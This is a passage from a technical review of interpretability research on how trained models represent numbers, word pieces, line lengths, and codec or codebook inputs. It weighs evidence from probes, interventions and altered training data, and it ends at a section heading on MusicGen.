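Multiples of ten are unusually common in ordinary text because people round. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in a collection of British English. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, compared with 881 times for 99 and 429 times for 101. In their statistical model, multiples of ten were about 12 times as frequent as other numbers of similar size, and numbers such as 50, 200 and 250 were more frequent still. Jansen and Pollmann, in *On Round Numbers* (2001), found similar patterns in Dutch, English, German and French.

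In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues, including all four researchers from the 2024 study, tested whether this is enough to produce the peaks. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba, in an LSTM they trained themselves, and in the static word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The peaks remained even when they used no model and represented each number only by its frequency in the training text.

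A random-weight control would not have revealed this explanation. The vectors in an untrained embedding table are independent random draws, so their spectrum is flat on average. A researcher who compared trained and untrained tables would correctly conclude that the peaks come from training, but could easily also conclude that the model had learned arithmetic.

The control that Štefánik and colleagues used has a similar gap. They compared number tokens with randomly chosen other tokens, whose strongest frequencies did not match across models. But a random list of words has no numerical order, so there is no reason for every tenth word to appear more often in text. Models trained on similar text could agree about numbers because the text contains the same round numbers. In the same study, though, probes built from sine waves identified the exact number from hidden states with over 80% accuracy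 in almost all cases tested, which would not be possible if the hidden states reflected only how often each number appears in text.

### Reading the remainder from an embedding

If the periodic components encode something useful for arithmetic, a probe should be able to read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder of 157 after division by 10, written 157 mod 10, is 7. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict $n$ mod $T$ and tested them on numbers left out of the probes' training. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

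$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 (or 100%) for perfect prediction, whatever the number of classes.

For a fair comparison, the models were designed to be similar in size and trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. All used Llama 3's tokenizer, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network that, unlike an LSTM, updates its memory by a linear rule.

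| Representation of each number | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for $n$ mod 2 | κ for $n$ mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer embedding | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet embedding | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM embedding | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The transformer's score for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe could not use the LSTM's embeddings to tell the last digits apart.

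The LSTM's failure is more informative than the frequency's, because a frequency is only one value per number, and a linear probe can do little with one value. Even a value that perfectly marked multiples of ten would give a κ of only 11% for the last digit, because the probe would identify the zeros but have to guess among the other nine digits. The LSTM's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, as many as the transformer's, so a lack of dimensions does not explain its result.

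### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak and a readable remainder are different things. Sort the numbers into $T$ classes by their remainder $r$, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of a class and $\mu$ the average of all $N$ numbers, where $T$ divides $N$. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \ldots, (T-1)/T$. Then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2$$

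The power thus measures how far apart the class averages are, but not how widely the members of each class scatter around their average. How well a probe can separate the classes depends on both.

The theorem shows that no linear probe can beat guessing if the power $\Phi_T$ is zero. Nonzero power does not guarantee that a probe will do well, because however large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings on which every linear probe does barely better than guessing.

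The first half of the claim is slightly too strong as stated. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings 0, 1, 0 and −1, the even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. Yet the rule "odd if above 0.5" classifies three of the four correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, the probe used in the paper, because its best fit ignores the embedding when all class averages are equal.

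They prove the second half by constructing an example. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $m$ counts how many times $T$ fits into $n$, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

For the numbers from 0 to 24, with $T = 5$ and $A = 1$, the embedding of 7 is $2 + B$ because 7 = 2 + 1 × 5.

| | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 2, 7 and 12 (remainder 2) | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2, 12, 22 |
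| Embeddings of 3, 8 and 13 (remainder 3) | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3, 13, 23 |
| Power $\Phi_5$ | 50 | 50 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | At most 36% |

With the small $B$, each class forms its own cluster, and four cuts separate the five classes. With the large $B$, the numbers lie in their usual order, so the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 repeatedly. A linear probe for five classes can divide a line into at most five stretches with one label each, so it can get at most nine of the 25 numbers right. For the numbers 0 to 999 and $T = 10$, its accuracy is at most 10.9%. The power stays the same because $Bm$ has the same average in every class.

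The theorem concerns power, not how much a peak stands out. A large $B$ also adds power at the frequencies around 1/5, so the peak would no longer stand out in this small example. The LSTM is better evidence that researchers can be misled in practice, because its peaks were clearly visible.

In the LSTM, the differences between the class averages lie in directions where members of the same class also vary a lot. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which pass each layer's input on alongside its output, κ rose from chance to 85% for $n$ mod 2 and 39% for $n$ mod 10. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. They suggest that the original LSTM's embeddings captured little about numbers beyond their frequency, because the two spectra look so alike.

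### What the training text has to contain

Changing the training text shows more directly what the peaks and the readable classes depend on. Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on several altered versions of its data. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number in the text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. This kept 100 far more common than 101 but removed any relation between a number and its surrounding text, so "page 157" might become "page 20". The peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

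| Change to the training | κ for $n$ mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| The model sees at most 8 numbers at a time | 77% |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72% |
| The model sees at most 1 number at a time | 45% |
| The model sees 2 tokens at a time | 41% |
| Numbers come from another document, in their original order | 29% |
| Every number is an independent random draw | Chance |

All seven versions had nearly the same peaks, so how often each number token appears is enough to produce them. A plausible reason is that these models use the same table to look up tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the table has to reflect how likely each number is.

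The readable classes seem to depend most on the words around a number, though other numbers and a longer context also help. Replacing a document's numbers with those from another document keeps sequences such as "10, 20, 30" but breaks their link to the surrounding words. This made the classes less readable than preventing the model from seeing two numbers together did. Rounding could explain how the surrounding words distinguish multiples of ten from other numbers, but not how they distinguish numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7, a distinction the transformer mostly made.

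Static embeddings fall in between. Word2vec, one such method, reached 29% for $n$ mod 10 on the same text. The transformer reached 45% even when its context contained only one number at a time, so it extracted more from the surrounding words than word2vec did.

The optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, made a smaller difference. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a common choice, with the newer Muon. The peaks looked the same with both optimizers, but the scores for $n$ mod 10 differed. The transformer scored 85% with Muon and 72% with AdamW, while the recurrent network Mamba-2 scored 77% with Muon and 80% with AdamW.

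### Addition in chunks of three digits

Models can also acquire periodic embeddings from training on arithmetic alone, but then the tokenizer has a large effect. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to six digits. One tokenizer split the numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so 457812 became 457 and 812. The other had a single token for most numbers in the task. The model trained with chunks developed the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 and readable remainders, while the model trained with single tokens developed neither.

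Their explanation is that chunks turn addition into a problem that wraps around. To add 457,812 and 268,431, the model has to produce two tokens:

- **Last chunk:** 812 + 431 = 1,243, so the token is 243, with 1 to carry.
- **First chunk:** 457 + 268 + 1 = 726.

Each output chunk $c$ follows from the input chunks $a$ and $b$ and the carry $\gamma$, which is 0 or 1:

$$c = (a + b + \gamma) \bmod 1000$$

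A representation of size alone is poorly suited to modular addition, where 812 plus 431 can give a number smaller than either. Angles on a circle suit it better because they wrap around. If an angle represents each number, adding two angles gives the angle of the sum, even when the total exceeds a full turn.

Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 fit this task because those numbers divide 1,000. For example, dropping the thousand from 1,243 leaves its remainder after division by 10 at 3, but changes its remainder after division by 7 from 4 to 5. A model can therefore compute the last digit of the output chunk from the last digits of the inputs alone, whereas the chunk's remainder after division by 7 also depends on whether the sum passed 1,000.

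When each number is a single token, the model doesn't need to represent numbers on circles to add them. It has to pick the right token for each sum, and the sum never wraps around, so it could represent numbers along a line or in other ways.

The six-digit tokenizer also makes each number token rarer in training, because there are up to a million of them instead of a thousand. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, since the probes again stayed near chance when Fu and colleagues used only sums up to 999, where every number is a single, frequent token. In this setting, what the model learned depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one run suddenly learned to add new pairs of numbers after long training, and the other never did. On sums of up to nine digits, cut into chunks, the model learned the same structure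 with both optimizers and both seeds.

These results show that training on arithmetic alone is enough to produce periodic components when numbers span multiple tokens. In the 2024 study's control, Zhou and colleagues saw no such components in a model that learned addition from random weights, and took this as evidence that the components need pretraining. But every number in their sums was a single token, so the control doesn't show that pretraining is needed for multi-token numbers.

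Wrapping around does not fully explain the periodic structure. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable, as expected. In base 16 they found no readable remainders, only peaks at arbitrary frequencies, even though sums in base 16 also wrap around and preserve whether a number is even or odd. They point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so each splits into two smaller problems that a model can solve separately, whereas 16 can't be split into factors that have no common divisor. This explanation fits the three bases they tried, but it implies that chunked addition encourages periodic structure only under some conditions and does not force it.

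### A circle of months

A regular geometry can come from word statistics without any arithmetic. In language models, for example, the embeddings of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circle in word2vec-style embeddings built from Wikipedia text.

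They derive it from how often months occur together. Word2vec approximately encodes the strongest patterns in a table of

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Suppose this value depends only on how many months lie between the two, so that January and March are related as June and August are. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. The two strongest complete one cycle a year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

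The circle survives even if one deletes all co-occurrences between months from the table. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near December and "beach" near August. The theory covers word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that language models also adapt to context, for example when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month. Like the peaks for numbers, the circle does not require a transformer, but it depends on which words occur together and not just on how often each occurs.

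A model can have such a circle without calculating with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the month question's total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The total was present by layer 18, but the answer did not appear on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

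The number circles contribute to the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues found directions with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in ordinary addition, and changing the hidden state along them changed these answers. They had to make the changes ten times as strong as the natural signal, so other components probably carry some of the information too.

### What comes from the text, the tokenizer and training

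In models trained on ordinary text, the peaks thus reflect how often people write each number, while the readable remainders depend on what the model learns from context. The remainders are readable in larger models too. Fu and colleagues found a κ of at least 98% for $n$ mod 2, 5 and 10 in each of eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, also reached 84% for $n$ mod 7. No single digit determines that remainder, so round numbers and last digits cannot explain this result.

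The tokenizer's contribution is harder to isolate for ordinary text, because the experiments that changed only the tokenizer used addition problems. The best available comparison is between two already trained models. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each digit on a circle. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B, which gives each number up to 999 a single token, and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. Similar results with such different tokenizers suggest that base-10 structure does not depend on three-digit tokens. But the models differ in other ways, and Mistral's tokenizer supplies the last digit directly, because that digit is the token the probe reads. Only the earlier digits have to reach that token through attention.

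The same caution applies to longer numbers in general. Fu and colleagues also report nearly perfect scores for $n$ mod 10 on numbers up to 999,999, from hidden states at the last token. That token always contains the number's last digit, so its embedding alone could supply the answer.

Evidence that models use periodic structure has to come from interventions. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's hidden state for a number with the nearest point on their fitted helix. This restored most of the real hidden state's effect on the model's answer, more than twice as much as a polynomial with the same number of terms did. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not restore the effect. Levy and Geva tried to change one digit of a number in Llama 3 by 5 and got exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half of the answers came close.

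These interventions and the filtering experiments by Zhou and colleagues therefore still support the claim that pretrained language models use periodic components to help them add, although the peaks themselves are not good evidence for it.

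## How trained models rebuild words and characters from tokens

A tokenizer can hide structure as well as supply it. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. If a hidden state represents the whole word, the layers above the embedding table must have built that representation. Tokens also aren't labelled with their character counts, so a model that tracks line length has to work out those counts itself.

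### Joining the pieces of a word

Researchers call this assembly of words from tokens "detokenization." Elhage and colleagues coined the term in 2022, after finding neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model received the word as two tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the process in GPT-2 from the model's weights, without running it on any text.

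An attention head computes a score that determines how much one position draws on an earlier one. In the first layer, the input at each position is a token embedding plus a position vector, so the score splits into six terms. One of them depends on the two tokens and, apart from scaling, not on their positions:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W$ contains the head's trained weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are scaling factors. When the current token is "iens", one head scores "sap" highest of all 50,257 tokens and "Al" second, which would make "sapiens" and "Aliens". On average, this head's scores predicted with an AUC of 0.88 which tokens come directly before a given token in web text. Two other terms, which depend mainly on position, favour nearby tokens. Together, these terms direct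 attention to a nearby token that often comes before the current one.

The embeddings come from the front-end, but $W$ belongs to the first attention layer, so the pairing is partly learned there. The pairing reflects how often tokens occur together, which is also why "Jackson" gets high scores with "Peter" and "Michael". The weights show which tokens the head tends to attend to, but not whether the model then builds a representation of the word.

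Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of such a representation in hidden states. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both that token and the preceding ones. The same happened at the end of multi-token words in Wikipedia, but not at other tokens.

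"Erasure" here means that a linear probe can no longer recover the pieces. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost certainly produce different hidden states, so the information is still there in principle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole, although the probe's failure doesn't show what replaced them.

They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. At each token in the sequence, they used probes for the two tokens before it, and at the last token they also used the probe for that token itself. For each of these $2n+1$ predictions, they measured how far the probability of the correct token drops between an early layer and one eight layers later. The score is

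$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{inside}} + D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{outside}}}{2n+1}$$

where $D_{\text{inside}}$ is the total drop for preceding tokens that belong to the sequence, $D_{\text{outside}}$ is the total for tokens that come before it, and $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token itself. For "northeastern", the score rises if "he" becomes unreadable at "astern", and falls if the word before "northeastern" becomes unreadable at "n".

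Feucht and colleagues cut 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences, which gave about 1,800 "implicit vocabulary items" for Llama-2-7b and 900 for Llama-3-8b. Of Llama-2's items, 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, compared with 5% of Llama-3's. Some of the others were set phrases such as "gold medalists". The method also missed over 98% of the multi-token words in the articles, even for Llama-2. The erasure pattern is therefore clear on average, but it is a poor way to list a model's implicit vocabulary.

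### Splitting words that the tokenizer keeps whole

Interventions provide stronger evidence that models join word pieces. Busigin and Pinter (*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, 2026) split 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7b, so that the model had to read "table", for example, as "ta" and "ble". They measured how well the model joined the pieces by how similar the last piece's hidden state was to the whole word's near the top of the network.

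This similarity predicts how the model continues the text. The model's top prediction for the next token after a split word matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed the predictions, but after "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

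To find where the joining happens, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at a time from a successful split into a failed one. For example, "po" plus "or" succeeds, while "err" plus "or" fails. Both end in "or", so whatever distinguishes the words at that position must arrive through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the hidden state for "poor". Under a slightly different measure, the figure was 51% for word pieces and only 6% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", so the effect is largely specific to joining.

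When the two words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the earlier piece and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. The second step is less certain, because the copied feed-forward output would carry information about the last piece even if the network had not combined the two.

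The same two steps appeared in twelve models. Joining the pieces of a word took up to five layers in models that encode relative position by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors. But the method needs a whole-word hidden state for comparison, so it cannot test "northeastern", which Llama-2 always receives in pieces, or most names. These include the place names for which averaged input embeddings predicted location much less well than later layers did.

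### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum width, and the length of the next word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

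| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Length of the current token | Its vector in the embedding table |
| Characters in the line so far | Attention heads in the first two layers |
| Line width | Attention, at the line-break tokens |
| Characters remaining | Attention heads that compare the count with the width |
| Whether the next word fits | Later layers |

A token always has the same spelling, so training can store its length in the embedding table. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same length, and the averages formed a rippled circle, ordered by length. A probe for token length could therefore succeed at layer 0. But a token's vector is the same at the start and the end of a line, so the layers after the embedding must compute the running count of characters in the line.

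Five attention heads in the first layer do much of the character counting. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the previous line break. After that, it spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. The share of attention on the line break gives a rough token count, which the head converts into characters at about four per token. It then adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average. The heads cover different parts of the line, and their summed outputs predict the character count with an R-squared of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

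These scores need a baseline, because counting tokens alone would also score well. Tokens average about 4.5 characters. If their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5, multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by 4.5 predicts the character count in 150-character lines with an R-squared of about 0.94. An R-squared of 0.93 therefore cannot show that the model takes token lengths into account. The length adjustment in the heads' weights is better evidence that it does.

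Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages followed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of the variation in six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need hidden states of very different sizes. A curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while the hidden states stay similar in size.

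The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Let $c_i$ be the vector for a count of $i$ characters and $w_k$ the vector for a line width of $k$. Certain attention heads multiply them by weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which in effect rotate one curve against the other so that the score

$$(W_Q c_i)^\top (W_K w_k)$$

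is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break just before the current line is full. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the space remaining. In the later layers, this estimate and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

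Interventions show that the model uses the count. Removing the six dimensions increased the prediction error mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, replacing the vector for the count with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, shifted the attention of some counting heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

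### Line counting in open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeated part of the study on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks that each model predicted and the result of the best linear probe for the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R-squared | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
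| GPT-2 (all sizes for line breaks, one for the probe) | 12% to 20% | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

The averages again formed smooth curves in the models with high probe scores, but the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku. Size does not explain which models succeed. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of line breaks, while the much larger GPT-2-XL predicted 20%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this gap to differences in training text.

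All of these R-squared values are below the 0.94 that a token count might reach, so they don't show that open models add up token lengths. The models' line breaks are better evidence. A 150-character line has about 33 tokens, and under the same assumptions a token count would typically misjudge its length by 14 characters, or two to three words, so a model that only counted tokens would struggle to put most breaks in the right place. But Sinii and Balagansky scored only the positions where a break was due, so predicting breaks too early as well did not lower a model's score. The replication included no interventions, so it supports the claim that line position is readable in several model families but does not establish that they use Haiku's mechanism.

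### The same text cut differently

A vocabulary that contains "revolution" may also contain "re", "vol" and "ution". The tokenizer always picks the same segmentation, but a researcher can feed the model a different one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) notes that any change in the output then comes from the segmentation alone, because the text, the vocabulary and the trained weights stay the same. The test also doesn't require retraining the model with another tokenizer.

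In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how a Llama model with 1 billion parameters represents different segmentations of the 1,000 most frequent English words. They drew 50 alternative segmentations of each word at random. At every layer, they normalised the hidden states and measured the average distance between those for the alternative segmentations and those for the usual one.

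Steger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. Fine-tuning with randomly varied segmentation reduced the distances, especially in the deeper layers, while fine-tuning with the usual segmentation did not. Varied segmentation also made the answers more stable. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 64.2% when the questions were randomly segmented, but the most varied kinds of fine-tuning prevented any drop. When the researchers searched for the most harmful segmentation of each question, the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 6.1%, compared with 69.6% after one kind of varied fine-tuning.

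Training thus partly determines how much a hidden state depends on segmentation. But shorter distances between the hidden states of a word's different forms do not alone prove that the model recognises them as the same word, because fine-tuning could have pushed the hidden states of all words closer together. Measuring the distances between different words would test for this.

A model can come to process different segmentations of the same text more similarly without special training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) measured OLMo-2-7B's hidden states at the end of programming prompts throughout pretraining. As training went on, alternative segmentations shifted these states less, though the shift never reached zero. The exception was the final hidden state, where the shift grew, but that state differs from the previous one only by a rescaling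 step. Typing errors produced the same pattern in the average shift, so the model may have learned to tolerate altered text in general rather than learned how its tokens are spelled.

*TokDrift* (2025) reports a similar pattern across layers for code. Two versions of a program that behave the same but differ in variable names or spacing had hidden states with almost no similarity at the input layer, but much more in later layers. These edits change the characters as well as the segmentation, so they do not isolate the effect of segmentation.

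### From single characters back to tokens

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed text to the models one character at a time, the most extreme segmentation. At each character, they compared the hidden state with the embedding table and listed the five best-matching tokens. They counted a normal token as recovered if it appeared in any of the lists for that text. The table shows results on easy science questions, with recovery at each model's best layer.

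| Model | Accuracy, usual tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

The models rebuilt many of the tokens that their tokenizers would normally have supplied. Yang and colleagues then removed each token's direction from the hidden states of its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in early layers but hardly changed when it began in late ones. When they blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers, the models rebuilt fewer tokens.

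However, recovery does not explain the differences between models. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Either Qwen depends less on rebuilding tokens, or it represents the rebuilt words in a form that a comparison with the embedding table does not detect.

### Whether a model treats two token sequences as the same word

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (January 2026) tested this through the models' output in *Say Anything but This*. They put some words of a news article in brackets and told the models to replace only those words. Across over 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote the same word again with different tokens, for example "un", "bel" and "ievable" in place of a single token for "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these "phantom edits" and argue that the models mistook a new token sequence for a new word.

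A simpler explanation for many of these cases may be that the model copied the word and failed to replace it, and the brackets changed the word's token. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits swapped one single token for another, mostly versions of a word with and without a space in front. A word has no space in front when it directly follows a bracket but has one in running text, so adding or dropping the brackets is enough to change the token.

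Blocking the tokens that produced phantom edits made those edits rare and led to more real replacements. But blocking a token makes the word harder to repeat, whatever caused the repetition, so this result does not show that the model had confused two token sequences that spell the word. Ayoobi and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their results are weak evidence about how similarly the models represent the two sequences.

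### Unusual segmentations are also unfamiliar

If a hidden state changes a lot when the segmentation changes, it may depend on the token boundaries, or the change may occur because the new sequence is unlike anything in the model's training data. An experiment by Steger and colleagues suggests how strong the second effect can be. They trained two small language models from random weights, one on the usual segmentation and one on varied segmentations. On text with one random split for every two tokens, the first model had a perplexity of 475 and the second had a perplexity of 30. Lower perplexity is better, since a perplexity of 30 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if 30 tokens were equally likely to come next.

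Models may also treat an unusual segmentation as misspelled text. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models without instruction tuning on prompts split into single characters, and the models produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". The replies were sometimes relevant to the prompt, which suggests that the models had recovered its meaning but were imitating its apparent misspellings. Instruction-tuned models performed much better. With random segmentation, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average across 20 benchmarks, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%.

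An unfamiliar segmentation can even help. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining it. They grouped digits in threes from the right, instead of from the left as the model's tokenizer does.

Because of this confound, a hidden state that stays the same is more informative than one that changes. Suppose a probe in the experiment with numbers above 99 succeeds on a model that has one token for each number. A researcher could feed the model 157 as 1, 5 and 7, and test the same probe on the last digit's hidden state. If the probe still works across many numbers, its success does not depend on the single-token vectors in the embedding table. If it fails, the unfamiliar split into digits could be the cause. Even success would not show that the model would have learned the same representation with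 a different tokenizer. Testing that requires retraining.

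## Codecs, codebooks and autoencoder latents in music, speech and image models

A text tokenizer is simple enough that a researcher can work out what information it supplies, such as how many digits a number has, but the front-ends of most music, speech and image generators are neural networks. Developers train these networks on large collections of recordings or pictures and then freeze them, by which point they may already group sounds by phoneme or pictures by the objects in them. A control that randomizes the main model's weights leaves this learned structure in place, so a researcher has to probe the front-end's own output to measure it.

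### What a trained front-end can already contain

*MuseTok* (2025) examines a tokenizer for written music that learned its codes without labels. The codes it used most often were largely different for single melodies, chorales and polyphonic pieces. Transposing a piece changed the codes by an amount that depended on the interval, and the intervals ranked in much the same order for upward and downward shifts. No generator was involved, so if a generator trained on these codes appeared to represent texture or intervals, the tokenizer could be the source.

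Image front-ends differ greatly in this respect. A common test is to train a linear probe to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The first and last rows of the table come from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), and the middle row comes from *DINO-Tok* (2025).

| Front-end | What it learned from | Linear probe accuracy |
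|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | Rebuilding images | About 8% |
| DINO-Tok's discrete codes | Features of the vision encoder DINO | 77.2% |
| DINOv2-B, frozen | Images without labels | 84.5% |

*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) also reports that a linear probe can barely separate the categories in the latent of a later Stable Diffusion autoencoder. The latent still contains the category, since the decoder can rebuild a recognisable picture from it. A generator that made categories easy for a linear probe to separate would have added much to the first front-end and very little to the last.

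According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), a codec trained only to rebuild sound may store meaning in a form that language models predict inefficiently, so some developers now train codecs on semantic targets as well. The music generator MusicLM first predicts a speech encoder's tokens, then those of a codec.

### Frozen codebook vectors as token embeddings

Unlike MusicGen, which receives only the index of each codebook entry, the image generator DAR receives the codebook vectors themselves. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Direction-Aware Diagonal Autoregressive Image Generation*, built it on a tokenizer that turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of codes, using a codebook of 16,384 vectors with 256 numbers each. They used this codebook as the transformer's embedding table and froze it. The input for code $k$ is

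$$h_0 = g(z_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the frozen codebook vector and $g$ is a small trained network with two layers, which converts the vector to the transformer's width.

If two codes have nearly the same vector, $g$ will map them to nearly the same input unless training makes $g$ very steep. In a model with its own embedding table, the same two codes would start from unrelated random vectors. A probe at layer 0 of DAR could therefore detect an orderly arrangement of codes that the transformer did not produce.

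Xu and colleagues also trained versions that learned their embeddings from scratch. They scored image quality by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Because DAR fills in the picture along diagonals, it has direction modules that indicate to the transformer where the next code lies.

| FID | Learned from scratch | Frozen codebook |
|---|---|---|
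| Without direction modules | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| With direction modules | 1.71 | 1.60 |

The frozen codebook helped noticeably only in combination with the direction modules. Xu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal representations, but their paired versions would let an interpretability researcher test the codebook's contribution. Both versions read the same codes in the same order, but only one uses the codebook's vectors. If both arranged the codes by colour, for example, those vectors could not be the whole explanation. The amount of structure a model can take from the vectors depends on the codebook. Shin and colleagues found that the vectors in another generator's codebook were spread almost evenly, which suggests that they offer little structure.

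### Music theory in MusicGen

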